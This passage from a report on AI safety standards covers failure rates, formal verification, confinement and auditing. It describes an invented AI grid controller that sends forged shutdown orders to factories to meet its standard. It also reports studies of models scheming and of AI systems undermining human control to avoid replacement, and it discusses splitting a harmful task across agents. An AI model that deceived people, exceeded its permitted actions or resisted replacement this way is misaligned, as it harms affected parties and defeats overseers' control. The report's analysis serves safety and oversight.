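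Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. One influential paper considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only if it could do that much harm, and who decides. Carmakers can derive detailed safety requirements from ISO 26262, but frontier AI has no equivalent standard.

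This criticism applies even more strongly to a borrowed number, because a failure rate means nothing until someone has defined a failure. Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That may be a large improvement, but the percentages aren't rates per hour or per year, so nobody can compare them with a limit in aviation or electricity.

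Feakins and colleagues want to rebuild AI safety cases. They sketch one that covers the choice of training data, training, release and monitoring after release. The literature they criticise is only about two years old, and they acknowledge that parts of it already discuss development. Their sketch relies on published research and doesn't assess a particular model. Still, a developer could start covering all these stages now, without waiting for agreement on a numerical standard.

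### Security without a failure rate

ARIA chose cybersecurity as its first application, although the field has no accepted failure rate. Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why a rate is hard to estimate. Attackers adapt to new defences, so data from past attacks go out of date. Many organisations keep breaches secret, and one attack can spread through connected systems.

Suppose a program fails on only one input in a billion billion. If it receives a billion random inputs a day, it will fail about once in 2.7 million years. That rate describes accidental failures well, and it would satisfy any regulator in this report's other sectors. But an attacker who finds the failing input by studying the code can send it immediately and repeatedly, so the rate is almost useless for estimating the risk of attack.

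Verified software therefore uses specifications without a rate. Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification describes for every possible input. A specification for sorting a list might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

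Other specifications rule out a whole class of vulnerability. Imagine a server that checks a connection by asking the user for a word and its length, then sending the word back. An attacker sends "hat" but claims that it has 500 letters. A careless program returns the three letters and the next 497 characters in its memory, which may include someone's password. The specification could require, for every request:

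characters returned ≤ characters received

In the notation used for guaranteed safe AI, ψ is the probability of breaking this rule, and the permissible set contains only zero. The specification requires no accident record, and the proof covers every input, including any an attacker might choose.

Such proofs have worked on real equipment. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps other programs isolated from one another. Ammann acknowledges that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with software size, but expects AI to change this. Her possible targets for verification include encryption software, operating systems and compilers, which translate programs into machine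 instructions.

An attacker can still target whatever the proof leaves out. A stolen password works even when the software is correct, and a processor fault may break an assumption the proof depends on. The proofs also cover programs, not the AI model that may have written them. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, and the success of seL4 doesn't contradict that expectation.

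### Harms between sectors

Sector standards also don't cover harm that an AI system does outside the sector. Suppose an AI grid controller with an internet connection forecasts a shortage at six o'clock and sends several factories forged emergency orders to shut down. The factories comply, and demand falls below the available capacity. The controller has met the grid standard through fraud, because the hour adds nothing to loss-of-load expectation and the voltage stays in its band.

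The example is invented, but Song and colleagues report evidence that AI systems have already used a limited ability to undermine human control in some scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced.

A developer could add the standards of neighbouring sectors, but some harms belong to none of them. Song and colleagues note that people can split some harmful tasks into individually harmless steps. One AI agent might collect the names of a company's staff, another write a polite message and a third register a web address. Only someone who sees all three steps would recognise preparations for fraud. Sorting AI systems by sector may make this worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a badly drawn category can lead an organisation to consider too few uses, and that companies may try to fit their products into the category with the lightest rules.

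The specification can instead list what the system may do and forbid everything else. A battery controller might be allowed to send only three commands: charge, discharge and wait. This rules out forged orders even if nobody thought of them. The approach depends on software that reliably blocks every other route out of the controller, which is the kind of property verified software can guarantee.

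### What confinement costs

Confinement works well when the job needs only a few simple outputs. Song and colleagues consider AI hardest to control when it combines autonomy, high ability and a wide range of skills. They expect that a future car that drives better than any person would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do nothing else. It could still crash, and they warn that cars that drive safely among people may not do so among other self-driving cars. A sector standard suits that remaining risk because it concerns the job itself.

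Limiting a system to a few commands prevents it from using much of the information it has. Suppose the battery controller could infer from news reports that a strike will close a gas terminal tomorrow. With only three commands, it can't warn the operators. If the developer lets it write to them, it can warn them but also mislead them, and no verifier can check an ordinary sentence for every way it might influence a reader. Software that designs drugs or advises a minister is useless without open-ended outputs like these.

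A developer can avoid part of this problem by using the powerful model only to write a small program. A verifier then checks the program, and the operators run it without the model. Song and colleagues compare this with a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how he recognises his mother. The approach suits battery scheduling much better than reading X-rays, because nobody knows how to write the rules for reading an X-ray.

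Confining a general-purpose model to narrow tasks also requires a specification for each task. If a utility used one model for 40 tasks, and each specification took four people three months, the work would take 40 person-years. Existing standards would save some of that effort, but only for the tasks they cover. A competitor that skipped the work could offer a more flexible product sooner, so confinement is unlikely to spread unless regulators or customers insist on it.

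### Auditing what people can still read

Borrowed standards become more useful when AI produces too much for people to check. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 recreated a 16,000-line program for biologists, work that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can review output like that line by line as fast as AI produces it, but people can still debate the specification, which may be only a few lines long.

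Another advantage of a borrowed specification is that experts already know its faults. A grid planner may be unable to follow an AI controller's code, but she knows what 3 hours of loss-of-load expectation means and that it doesn't measure the depth of a shortage. Ammann wants tools that help such experts by finding awkward examples. A tool might show the planner a battery controller that shortens a shortage by making it deeper, and she could then tighten the specification before anyone installed the controller.

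Familiarity can also make an auditor careless. She may approve the 3-hour limit because she has used it for years, without noticing that the developer now applies it to a controller with internet access. The tool would also have to search for examples outside the grid, which it can find only if the world model includes factories and forged messages.

Auditing a specification also cannot replace judging outputs when nobody can write down what makes an output good. People can state in advance what counts as a sorted list or a safe voltage, but they would still have to read a legal opinion or a plan to reorganise a hospital to judge it.

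Finally, a proof helps only if it applies to the system that is running. Ammann points out that a regulator who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it does. If the company replaced the controller last week, the planner could check every line of the specification and still learn nothing about the new controller.
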